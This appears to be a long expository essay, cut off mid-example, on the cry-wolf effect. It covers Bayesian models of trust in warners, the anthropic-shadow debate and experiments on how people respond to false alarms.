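Police forces set limits on how many false calls they will tolerate from a burglar alarm. Under the police chiefs' rule for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, officers respond to a registered alarm until it has made three false calls in any 12 months (Watson, 2017, *Police Requirements & Response to Security Systems*). To get the response back, the owner of a modern system must normally fix the cause and go 90 days without a false call. In Scotland, according to NSI, which certifies alarm companies, four false calls in a year lower the priority of the response and three more end it.

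Such rules were introduced because false alarms caused a lot of waste. 4NI's *RUC change policy to ensure fewer false alarms* (2001) reports that 95% of the 35,000 alarm calls to Northern Ireland's police in a year were false.

The two-type model gives a tolerance of three if the police start with even odds, have a threshold of 10%, and expect a good alarm to be right half the time and a poor one 0.1% of the time. But on the same assumptions, one genuine call should offset about nine false ones, whereas genuine calls don't affect the three-call count. The rule for personal attack alarms looks even odder, because under Devon and Cornwall Police's *Installation of a Security System* they lose their response after two false calls instead of three, although an attack on a person is worse than a burglary. Higher stakes should increase tolerance, unless the police expect an alarm set off by a person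 to be right more often.

A better defence of these rules is that they give an owner who is about to lose police cover a reason to repair the alarm. The model leaves this out because it assumes that a poor source never improves.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula counts every false alarm as a separate test of the source. But if a broken sensor sets off five alarms in one night, they are closer to one test than to five. If all false alarms came in groups like this, 23 tests would take 115 alarms. The conditions that led to a false alarm can also make the next warning more likely to come true. *VigiFlood* (2020), which describes a simulation game about French flood alerts, notes that heavy rain without a flood may leave the soil saturated and the rivers high. People should then be more alert at the next warning, even if they trust the forecaster slightly less.

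An intelligent enemy breaks the assumption more seriously. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an adversary who can delay an attack to undermine the credibility of the expert who warned of it. Such an adversary could use a fixed tolerance number to work out how long to wait.

The audience must also be able to see whether a warning came true. *VigiFlood* notes that French alerts cover a whole department, so an alert followed by a flood in one valley can look like a false alarm in the next. Suppose a flood follows half of a good forecaster's alerts and reaches a fifth of the villages each time. Any one village is then flooded after 10% of alerts. With the starting beliefs and a 1% threshold, villagers who expect half of the alerts to bring a flood to their own village will give up on the forecaster after 6 alerts without one, when they should have waited for 23.

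Some warnings prevent the event they describe. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, observe that a terrorist may put off an attack because the public is on alert, and the public may then mistake the quiet for a false alarm. If a source were right 10% of the time and its warnings stopped half of the attacks it correctly foresaw, a quiet outcome would count only about half as much against the source as it would if warnings stopped none. The police rule similarly counts an alarm without visible damage or entry as false unless someone proves otherwise, even though the siren may have scared off a burglar.

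A source's reliability can change over time, so older false alarms should count for less. If each past false alarm loses 4% of its weight whenever another arrives, the starting audience should stop after 53 false alarms instead of 23. At 5% it should never stop, because the weighted total never exceeds the equivalent of 20 new ones. The police rule similarly counts only false calls from the past 12 months, so an alarm that makes two in every 12-month period keeps its police response indefinitely.

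Sources can also have precisions other than 0.1% and 10%, so an audience could instead model a source's precision with a beta distribution, with α = 1 and β = 19. The first warning would then have a 5% chance of coming true, almost the same as in the two-type model, but the audience should tolerate 80 false alarms and stop obeying the source after the 81st. It should tolerate more because the distribution includes sources that are right 2% or 3% of the time, which are still worth obeying and often produce long runs of false alarms. The two-type model's figure of 23 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no source's precision falls between 0.1% and 10%, and an audience that can't justify this assumption should be slower to give up.

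The cost of protection may also rise. A family that evacuates for the sixth time in a year may have used up its leave and savings, although the Warning Compliance Model assumes the same cost each time. If every response made the next one 5% more expensive, the starting audience should stop responding after 14 false alarms. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) separates fatigue from distrust, using the example of judges who receive risk predictions from an algorithm. A judge with limited capacity responds less after many high-risk predictions, whether or not they were correct, while a distrustful judge responds less after seeing mistakes. An observer can tell the two apart after a run of correct warnings, because only the judge with limited capacity will respond less.

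## Does an unreliable warner mean that the danger is small?

Aesop's villagers stayed at home because they had decided that the boy's shouts were worthless. His lies justified that judgement, but the villagers also behaved as though no wolf would come, which his lies did not justify.

Warnings from a worthless source have a likelihood ratio of one, so they don't change the odds of the hazard. If wolves come on 1% of days and the boy shouts at random, the chance of a wolf after a shout is still 1%. If the villagers had raised their estimate to 5% because they trusted his earlier shouts, they should lower it to 1%, but no further, when they learn that he shouts at random.

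Losing a source can even be a reason to take more precautions. When the source with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate was silent, the risk was only about 0.1%, so a villager with a threshold of 0.5% could rest. If that villager learns that the source is worthless, the risk is 1% every day, whether or not the source is silent, so the villager should guard the flock every day.

A warning should lower the probability of the hazard only if the source is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. The boy might shout on 10% of calm days, because he is bored, but on only 5% of days when a wolf is near, because he is hiding. His likelihood ratio is then one half, and a shout lowers the chance of a wolf from 1% to about 0.5%. A long list of false alarms is poor evidence of this pattern, since it shows only how often he shouts on calm days. The villagers would also need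 evidence that he shouts less often when a wolf is near.

### When absence of evidence counts

"The only person who warned of wolves is a liar, so there are no wolves" is an argument from ignorance, in which a lack of evidence for a claim is taken as evidence against it. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) maintain that some such arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue that the strength of such an argument depends on its content.

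The more likely a search would be to find evidence if a claim were true, the more finding none counts against the claim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a wolf is about. If the villagers search fresh snow, where they would find tracks 90% of the time if a wolf were about, finding none lowers that chance to about 0.1%. On bare rock, where they would find tracks only 5% of the time, finding none lowers it to 0.95%.

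The same test applies after the boy is exposed. A lack of honest reports is good evidence that there is no wolf if ten honest shepherds graze the same hill, but it is almost no evidence if only the boy goes there, because nobody honest was in a position to report one.

A weak warning can also lower belief when the audience expected a stronger one. In their work on being "damned by faint praise", Hahn and others explain that weak positive information can have this effect because the listener assumes the speaker has left out nothing important. If a shepherd searches the hill all night and reports only a rustle, listeners infer that there were no tracks or dead sheep. The inference would fail if the shepherd had no time to search or had reasons to hold something back.

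### What quiet years show

Quiet periods are evidence about the hazard itself, whoever was giving warnings. Statisticians often use a gamma distribution to estimate an unknown rate of events. Like the beta curves for the source, it has two running counts, but these are events and years, and its mean is events divided by years. A prior equivalent to one event in 100 years has a mean of 1% a year. After 20 quiet years, the mean falls to 1/120, or about 0.83% a year.

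If the warners knew nothing about the rate, that figure is the same whether the audience heard fifty warnings in those 20 years or none. Fifty failed predictions may provide fifty tests of the people who made them, but they still provide only 20 years of evidence about the hazard. Someone who treats each failed prediction as separate evidence that the danger is small counts the same quiet years several times.

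The estimate also falls slowly. An audience with a threshold of 0.5% would need 100 quiet years before it could safely relax. If its prior were based on more history, equivalent to ten events in 1,000 years, 20 quiet years would lower the estimate only from 1% to 0.98%.

### Learning about the source and the hazard together

If a warner may know something about the rate, the audience has to revise its beliefs about the warner and the hazard together. Suppose the people living below a volcano think there is a 20% chance that it is restless and an 80% chance that it is dormant. A restless volcano has a 5% chance of erupting each year, and a dormant one has a 0.1% chance. A geologist is equally likely to be informed or uninformed. An informed geologist warns if and only if the volcano is restless, while an uninformed one tosses a coin to decide whether to warn.

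A geologist warns of an eruption and repeats the warning every year for twenty years, but no eruption occurs. The repeated warnings add no new evidence, because they rest on the same judgement as the first.

| Possibility | Before the warning | After the warning | After 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless volcano, informed geologist | 10% | 28.6% | 14.4% |
| Restless volcano, uninformed geologist | 10% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
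| Dormant volcano, informed geologist | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Dormant volcano, uninformed geologist | 40% | 57.1% | 78.5% |

The warning raised the chance that the volcano is restless from 20% to 43%. The quiet years that followed lowered it to about 22% and halved the town's trust in the geologist, from 28.6% to 14.4%. So the town is right to lower both its trust in the geologist and its estimate of the danger.

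If the town then learns for certain that the geologist tossed a coin, the chance that the volcano is restless falls to 8.4%, the same as it would be after 20 quiet years with no warning. The discovery removes the warning's effect on the estimate, and the rest of the fall comes from the quiet years. The chance of an eruption next year is still about 0.5%, five times what it would be if the volcano were certainly dormant.

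The false alarms can't fully separate the two questions. In the table, if the volcano is restless, the geologist is twice as likely to be informed as uninformed. That ratio was two to one after the warning and is still two to one after 20 quiet years, because a quiet year is equally surprising in both cases. It would be the same after 200. The town needs other kinds of evidence:

- **An independent source.** If a geologist with separate instruments, just as likely to be informed, also warns after the 20 years, the chance that the volcano is restless rises from 22% to 45%. If this geologist sees no danger, it falls to 8.4%. One who merely copies the original warning should change nothing. In an experiment that compared independent sources with sources that shared a background, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model of how reports change trust.
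- **Near misses.** Magma may rise and then stall. If this happens in 30% of years at a restless volcano and 1% at a dormant one, a single case raises the chance that the volcano is restless from 22% to about 89%. If near misses also tend to follow the geologist's most urgent alarms, that is evidence that the geologist can see them coming.
- **Direct evidence about the mechanism.** The town can measure the magma chamber, and it can check whether the geologist's instruments work.

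Interpreting past survival also requires knowing the mechanism. *A pin and a balloon*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a tank that has come through a dozen battles because every shot missed, and a damaged plane that can still fly but can't land. Both have survived so far, but the plane is about to crash, while the tank is as fit for the next battle as any other tank.

### Hazards that grow

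The gamma estimate assumes that the hazard stays the same from year to year. If the hazard grows, the danger can be serious even after many years without an event.

Suppose a wolf pack grows by 20% a year, and the yearly chance of an attack starts at 0.1% and grows at the same rate. The chance of no attack in the first 20 years is 83%. With a constant risk of 1% a year it is 82%, so 20 years without an attack hardly help the villagers tell a growing hazard from a constant one. But in year 21 the growing pack has a 3.8% chance of attacking, compared with 1% if the risk is constant.

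Villagers who know how the pack has grown can correct for it by weighting each year by the number of wolves. Most of the 20 years had far fewer wolves, so all 20 count as only about five years with the pack at its present size. If the prior of one attack in 100 years refers to a pack of that size, 20 years without an attack lower the estimate from 1% to 0.95%. Weighting every year equally would lower it to 0.83%.

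A new hazard may have been absent for most of history. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year. Their bound does not cover risks that early humans did not face, such as nuclear or biological war. Similarly, thousands of years of failed doomsday predictions are evidence about people who predict doomsday, but much weaker evidence about a technology that is a few years old.

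### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore underestimate such hazards when they rely on the historical record. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe occurs in a given period and Q the probability that humanity survives it. For people who are alive afterwards, the probability that it occurred is:

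P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the result is one in eleven, so P is 5.5 times as large. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used these numbers for an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. As Q approaches zero, the ratio of P to the result grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

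They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards whose frequency people estimate from traces on Earth, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. They suggest using evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's luck, such as the number of asteroids now in orbit. Ćirković also considers other planetary systems. The star Tau Ceti may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun, so any Earth-like planet there has probably suffered worse impacts.

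*Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the argument to defend people who warn about AI. Ryan Briggs had pointed out that every past prediction of the world's end had failed. The post replies that people can notice a failed apocalypse only if they survive, so the failures are weak evidence of how good the predictions were.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thomas (2024) rejects the underlying argument. Thomas agrees that survivors of a dangerous world tend to find few catastrophes in their past. But a dangerous world is also unlikely to have any survivors, so being alive is evidence that the world is fairly safe. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

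A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose that people find one eruption in the last eleven periods, that each eruption had a 10% chance of sparing humanity, and that the true chance of an eruption is either one in two or one in eleven per period. Among worlds with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But humanity is about 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods at the lower rate. Dividing 281 by 3.9 shows that the whole record favours the lower rate by about 72 to one. Counting eruptions and ignoring survival gives the same answer.

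Human survival is evidence about how dangerous the world is, because the danger affected how likely survival was. The idea of a shadow appeals because survival seems like a fishing net with six-inch holes. Such a net would catch no small fish however many the pond held, so their absence from the catch shows nothing. Thomas replies that it depends on why the holes are so large. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, and human survival is like this second net.

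Others had already raised the objection. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though it acknowledges a high chance that it missed something. A commenter on the failed-apocalypses post argued that the rate of catastrophes affects whether people exist only through the catastrophes that occur, so once people know what occurred, they can learn nothing more about the rate from the fact that they exist. The post's defender replied that the dead observe nothing, so survivors are a biased sample.

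Thomas answers that reply by imagining Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill reads the same geological record as a human and can plainly treat a long quiet history as evidence of a low eruption rate. The human has the same evidence about eruptions and so should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that the full analysis depends on the disputed question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances if those chances also affect how many observers exist. Unless that question has an unusual answer, his argument is the stronger one, and survival should count as evidence in the ordinary way.

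The choice changes the risk estimate. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom designed a method to avoid the shadow when estimating the risk of events that would destroy Earth's whole cosmic neighbourhood. Their method implied, with 95% confidence, that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas calculates that the plain survival record supports a minimum of 4.5 billion years.

Failed predictions of extinction therefore count against the people who made them, as other false alarms do. But if a warning of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it, so an audience can't learn such a warner's hit rate from outcomes. It has to judge the warner on lesser events that people survive, including near misses, and on the evidence for the mechanism the warner describes.

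## Do people respond to false alarms as the models predict?

In the models, an audience stops acting on warnings once false alarms push the chance that the next warning will come true below the audience's cost-loss threshold. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way because they control how often an alarm is right, the penalty for a mistake and how much participants know about the source.

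Researchers measure two kinds of response. Compliance is acting when a warning comes, and reliance is refraining from action when none does. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance, but false alarms might also reduce reliance by making people less willing to trust that no warning means no danger.

Breznitz (1984), an early work on the psychology of false alarms, studied fear, particularly how people react to a new threat after an earlier one was cancelled. Fear is harder to compare with the Bayesian benchmark than decisions with points or money at stake, because no particular amount of fear is correct for a 10% risk.

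### When people know how good the alarm is

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested responses to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching. Only about 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

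Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it produces more mistakes than a fixed rule. Suppose an alarm is true with probability p, and nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones. Someone who responds to a share q of them makes the right decision with probability:

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while a matcher, who responds to a random quarter of them, is right only 62.5% of the time. Three quarters of the matcher's responses are wasted, and a quarter of the alarms they ignore are real. Accuracy changes linearly with q, the share of alarms obeyed, so the best q is always 0 or 1, unless p, the share of alarms that are true, is 50%, in which case every q does equally well. Higher stakes change the value of p at which people should switch from ignoring alarms to obeying them, but don't give them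 a reason to treat identical alarms differently.

Manzey and colleagues studied this choice in a simulated control room at a chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students used mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light signalled a faulty container, and the student had five seconds to send it back or let it pass. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so students should have sent containers back only if more than half of the red lights were correct. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them the system's exact record.

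In the two groups where 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students obeyed nearly all of them, as they should have. In the three groups where 10%, 30% or 50% were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and three obeyed almost every alarm. The table shows the loss from responding to only some alarms.

| Share of alarms that were true | Share that mixed responders obeyed | Right decisions this would give | Right decisions under the best fixed rule |
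|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 30% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 64% | 70% |

The mixed responders mostly erred by obeying too many alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm. By the benchmark, about half of the students in the low-precision groups ignored the alarms as completely as they should have, and most of the others ignored too few.

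The group averages hide this. When the share of true alarms was 50% or lower, the average response rate fell roughly in line with it, as if everyone had been matching. But that average combined people who ignored nearly every alarm with people who responded quite often. A town's response to sirens could likewise fall gradually because residents give up one by one, each at a different threshold.

The students who ignored the alarms hadn't lost faith in the system either. In every group it caught 80% of the faulty containers and went off for 40% of the good ones, so an alarm always doubled the odds that a container was faulty (a likelihood ratio of 2). Only the share of faulty containers varied, from about 5% to about 82%, so obeying an alarm made sense when most containers were faulty but not when few were.

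### When people can check for themselves

A second experiment, with 80 students, added a button that showed whether a container really was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. When 90% of alarms were false, most students checked almost every one, and none ignored nearly all of them. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. In the group where 90% of alarms were true, students often obeyed without checking, so they made the right decision on only 87%.

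Students checked more often than the benchmark would justify. At the pace of the first experiment, they earned a little over one point from eight seconds of arithmetic. Checking an alarm with a 10% chance of being true gained them only 0.4 points on average over ignoring it, because one time in ten it turned a two-point loss into a two-point gain. Students seemed to dislike missing a faulty container more than sending back a good one, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

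In a third experiment, with 60 students, Manzey and colleagues then lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. Only three students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In a fourth experiment, with another 60 students, they kept the quicker check but added an extra task. Students whose alarms were 90% false now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than nine in ten. The alarms were no less accurate than before, but the students had less attention to spare, which raises the cost of responding in the cost-loss model.

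Drivers can also check a warning, by looking at the road. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), 48 licensed drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds and pressed a key if they saw a hazard that required an immediate response. Half of the clips contained such a hazard. In the main block, 100 of the 200 clips came with a warning sound. The sound marked a real hazard in 80 of those clips for one group of drivers and in 50 for the other.

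The sounds made neither group faster or more accurate at detecting real hazards. Ignoring them was correct for the second group, whose sounds had a likelihood ratio of one. The first group's sounds had a ratio of 4, so in theory they were worth using. But drivers were already about 93% accurate, so a warning could help only a little, and Song and Wolfe acknowledge that a harder task might have shown a benefit.

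Some evidence suggests that the drivers gave up a useful cue. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where every clip contained a hazard and no sound was false, a sound played as the hazard appeared sped up responses. Song and Wolfe also point out that their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, whereas some simulator studies in which participants kept complying had eight or fewer. That difference fits a model in which each false alarm slightly lowers the warning's credibility, but it would also fit drivers simply getting used to a noise.

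Magpies become less watchful after repeated false alarms. Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, played recorded alarm calls to eight wild birds. Each bird heard one member of its group call eight times while a rubber snake moved in the grass, and another call eight times with no snake in view. The birds spent 59% of the time on the lookout after the first call without a snake, but only 9% after the eighth. With the snake, the share fell from 72% to 56%. When the researchers later played both callers' alarms without a snake, the birds responded less to the caller whose alarms had been false. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the birds considered who was calling as well as the call itself.

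### When the warnings are still worth obeying

People in the control room often had good reason to ignore alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested a case in which people should have kept responding. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes the experiment. The participants were 354 psychology students at the University of Washington, who played the role of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so the cost-loss threshold was a 20% chance of freezing. Some students received advice from a decision aid on whether to salt.

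The aid recommended salting 45 times in one condition, with 29 false alarms, and 56 times in another, with 38 false alarms. Students in the second condition followed the advice less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate.

It was also a mistake according to the benchmark. Of the 56 recommendations, 18 were correct, or 32%, well above the 20% threshold. Following all of them would have cost $56,000 and avoided $90,000 in penalties. A student who knew only that the aid had recommended salting should have salted every time in both conditions, so these students were too sensitive to false alarms.

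Still, the students had some reason to be impatient. If both groups faced the same nights, the more cautious aid issued 11 extra recommendations and caught only two extra freezes. That is 18%, slightly below the threshold at which a warning was worth obeying. Students would have done best to skip the extra warnings and obey the rest, but they could do that only if something marked the weaker warnings, as a stated probability does. LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions, whereas slightly lowering the number of false alarms made no significant difference to either.

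The experiment can't fully separate distrust from expense. Students who followed more recommendations also spent more of a fixed monthly budget of $35,000, so they may have ignored some recommendations to limit their spending.

### When people must learn from experience

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), participants had to work out for themselves how good their source was. The researchers recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for online studies. In each of ten seasons, a participant had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the weather turned extreme. A forecast gave the probability of extreme weather, between 15% and 85%, and came with a warning if it was 60% or higher. Participants then stated the most they would pay for complete protection.

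At the end, a computer picked one season to count and set a random price for protection. Participants bought protection only if the price was no higher than the amount they had stated. Under this rule, participants do best by stating what protection is really worth to them. For someone who cares only about the average payout, that amount is 500 points multiplied by the probability of extreme weather.

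The computer assigned participants in rotation to one of three forecasters, which is close to random assignment:

- The accurate forecaster always showed the true risk.
- The false-alarm-prone forecaster showed every risk of 15% to 40% as 60% to 85%. It also showed the two highest risks, 80% and 85%, as 35% and 40%.
- The miss-prone forecaster showed every risk of 60% to 85% as 15% to 40%, and the two lowest risks as 60% and 65%.

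False alarms occurred in 48% of the first nine seasons with the false-alarm-prone forecaster and in 13% with the accurate one. In the tenth season all three forecasters showed the true risk, so any difference in payments between the groups had to come from their earlier experience. The table compares average payments in that season with those of a benchmark participant who cares only about the average payout and has learned exactly how often extreme weather followed each forecaster's warnings and silences.

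| Forecaster | After a warning: benchmark | After a warning: actual | After no warning: benchmark | After no warning: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 363 | 330 | 138 | 170 |
| False-alarm-prone | 218 | 305 | 413 | 170 |
| Miss-prone | 88 | 349 | 283 | 202 |

After a warning, people who had experienced false alarms paid 25 points less than those who had received accurate forecasts. This cry-wolf effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The benchmark participant would have paid 145 points less.

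Some of this gap is unrelated to trust. Even the accurate group paid only 160 points more when a forecast came with a warning than when it didn't, while the benchmark rises by 225. Even with this weaker response, the false alarms should have lowered payments by about 103 points, four times the actual fall.

The record was also short, with the false-alarm group seeing only seven or eight warnings on average over nine seasons, and a cautious learner wouldn't abandon a good opinion of the forecaster so soon. But for a benchmark participant's payment to fall by only 25 points, they would have to start out as confident in the stated figures as if they had already seen about 36 warnings of the stated accuracy. The instructions said that participants would not learn how accurate their forecasts were, so they had no grounds for such confidence and responded too little to the false alarms.

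So the road-salting students overreacted to false alarms and the British participants underreacted. The experiments differ in many ways, but the strength of the evidence may explain the contrast. The false-alarm ratios in the two road-salting conditions were 64% and 68%, a difference that gave students very little reason to change their behaviour, while the British forecasters differed greatly. Augenblick and colleagues found with playing cards that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, which would lead to both mistakes.

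False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final payment about as much as those in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people don't regain trust in a warning once they have lost it. But the Bayesian models also give early and late false alarms equal weight if the source stays the same, because the order of successes and failures then carries no information. To show that people fail to regain trust when they should, an experiment would need a source that improves. The researchers cite one by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in which people who first saw large forecast errors remained distrustful after the forecasts got better.

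The stated probability affected payments much more than the history of false alarms did. People paid more when a forecast showed a higher risk, and those who had experienced false alarms raised their payments just as steeply as those who hadn't. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues take this as an argument for giving probabilities along with warnings. The result does show that people keep using the probabilities, but not that they are wise to do so. The forecaster prone to false alarms had stated a risk of 85% when the true risk was 40%, and a risk of 60% when the true risk averaged 37.5%. People should have relied on those figures far less than they did. The probabilities were useful in the tenth season only because the researchers had made them accurate again.

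### Do false alarms also damage reliance?

The psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms mainly affect compliance (acting on a warning), while misses mainly affect reliance (taking silence to mean safety). A Bayesian audience that estimates a source's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately behaves roughly this way. An audience that uses a single estimate of reliability, as in Olsson's model, would also lose trust in the source's silence after false alarms.

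The control-room results support Meyer's view. In the first experiment, green lights were right 98%, 93% and 86% of the time in the three groups with the most false alarms. Nearly everyone in those groups let the containers with green lights pass, even though 50% to 90% of the red lights had been false. However, Manzey and colleagues cite three other studies in which false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, and they did not design their own experiments to detect such an effect.

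Their students also trusted the absence of an alarm for too long. In the group with the most faulty containers, a green light (no alarm) was right only 41% of the time, so students should have sent back every container, whatever the light showed. Only two of them sent back nearly all the containers that got a green light.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced reliance on forecasts. After a forecast without a warning, people paid an average of 170 points whether they had previously seen false alarms or accurate forecasts. But the table shows that when the false-alarm-prone forecaster gave no warning, extreme weather followed more than 80% of the time, so participants should have paid far more. They had little chance to learn this because the average participant saw only one or two seasons without a warning. The equal payments are therefore weak evidence about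 whether false alarms affect reliance.

An audience might even have reason to rely more on a source that raises many false alarms, if those alarms come from a low threshold for warning rather than from poor information.

Misses have a less predictable effect on compliance. In the British experiment, people who had experienced misses paid 32 points more than the accurate group when there was no warning, as one would expect, and also 19 points more when there was one. They seem to have concluded that the forecasts generally understated the risk. But Hembach-Stunden and colleagues report that in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people complied less with an aid that had fewer false alarms and more misses. The results may differ because people can correct for probabilities that always run low by raising them, but can do little about a yes-or-no adviser that misses freezing nights except trust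 it less.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Real disasters have much higher stakes than these experiments, and field studies have produced conflicting results. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' review lists Simmons and Sutter (2009), who studied tornado casualties, and Ripberger and colleagues (2015), who surveyed the public, among those who found that false alarms reduce the response to tornado warnings. Dow and Cutter (1998) found no clear cry-wolf effect in hurricane evacuations. Trainor and colleagues (2015) and Lim and colleagues (2019) had mixed results for tornadoes.

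Confounding is one likely reason for the conflict. Places with many false alarms differ from other places in income, background risk and how cautious people are. Where tornadoes are rare, even an excellent forecaster will have a high false-alarm ratio. Residents there may also have fewer shelters and less practice using them, so a tornado could injure more of them even if everyone believed the warning. Researchers can't distinguish this from a cry-wolf effect using casualty figures alone.

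The studies also differ in what they count as a false alarm. Official records count warnings without a tornado, but residents respond to the record as they remember it. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought a larger share of warnings had been false trusted the National Weather Service less. This perceived share is closer to what the models describe, because an audience can update only on what it noticed. But distrust may instead cause the higher estimates, since people who already distrust the service may remember its false alarms better and forget the warnings that came true.

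The official figures can also be misleading, because most places receive few warnings. In the United States in 2003, 76% of tornado warnings were false. Suppose that rate applied equally in every county, and each county had received four warnings. By chance alone, about a third of the counties would have had only false alarms, and about a quarter would have had at least two warnings come true. An open-minded resident should draw only a modest conclusion from four warnings, and a researcher comparing these counties would find little or no effect of false alarms even if every resident were rational.

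The stakes also matter. Suppose 24% of warnings come true in one county and 15% in another, and residents of both know it. A family with a cellar might take shelter if at least 5% of warnings come true, so it should respond in both counties. A family that would have to drive to a shelter at night might have a threshold of 30%, so it should respond in neither. Only people with thresholds between 15% and 24% should behave differently in the two counties. A rational population can therefore show a strong cry-wolf effect or none, depending on how many people have thresholds in that range.

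This may help to explain the hurricane result. A hurricane can destroy a home and kill those who stay, so many coastal residents may have thresholds low enough to justify leaving again after an unnecessary evacuation. They can also follow the storm for days before they decide, so the official warning is only part of their evidence. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a European survey in which potential users of seasonal forecasts were willing to accept many false alarms to hear about extreme conditions.

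Researchers can't yet say how large the cry-wolf effect is outside the laboratory. Most of the field evidence is people's own accounts of what they did or would do. In 2026 the Global Safety Evidence Centre, part of the Lloyd's Register Foundation, published a systematic review of whether early warning systems reduce the harm from extreme weather. White reports in *Do early warning systems work?* that the reviewers started with about 25,000 studies and kept 111. Before the results were in, the Foundation wrote in *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems* that the review aimed to cover the effects of warnings and the barriers to their success, and false alarms are only one possible barrier.

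People may also believe a warning but be unable to act on it. *From alert to agency*, a report on the foundation's 2026 World Risk Poll, found that 36% of people who received a warning before a disaster could take no action. Of those who received one warning, 37% were able to act, compared with 64% of those who received three. The extra warnings may not have caused the difference, since people in richer countries are more likely to receive warnings and may also find it easier to act on them. But a researcher who assumes that everyone who stayed at home had stopped believing the forecaster will wrongly count people who couldn't leave, such as those without a car, as evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

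## What changes when the warner may gain from alarm?

People who issue warnings sometimes gain when others heed them, unlike the automated alarms in the control-room and road-salting experiments. A firm that sells storm shelters earns more after a storm warning, an agency may win a bigger budget, and the boy in Aesop's fable got company. Such a warner chooses its words with the audience's response in mind, and an audience that knows this will discount them. Economists model this as a game and look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

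### Warnings as cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that nobody can verify when it arrives and that doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. In Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), payoffs depend only on the true situation and the audience's action. Every such game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. For example, the villagers are right to ignore every cry if the boy's cries have nothing to do with wolves, and he has no reason to save his cries for wolves if the villagers always ignore him.

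Messages carry information only if the two sides share some interest and the warner wants different responses in different situations. The lonely boy wants the villagers to come whether or not there is a wolf. He would always send whichever message brought them, so the villagers can't learn from his cries whether there is a wolf.

A warner who exaggerates only moderately can still be useful. In Sobel's leading example, the warner and the audience both want a stronger response to a greater danger, but the warner always wants somewhat more. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the audience wants to spend an amount equal to the danger. The warner wants the audience to spend 10 more, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount that side wants.

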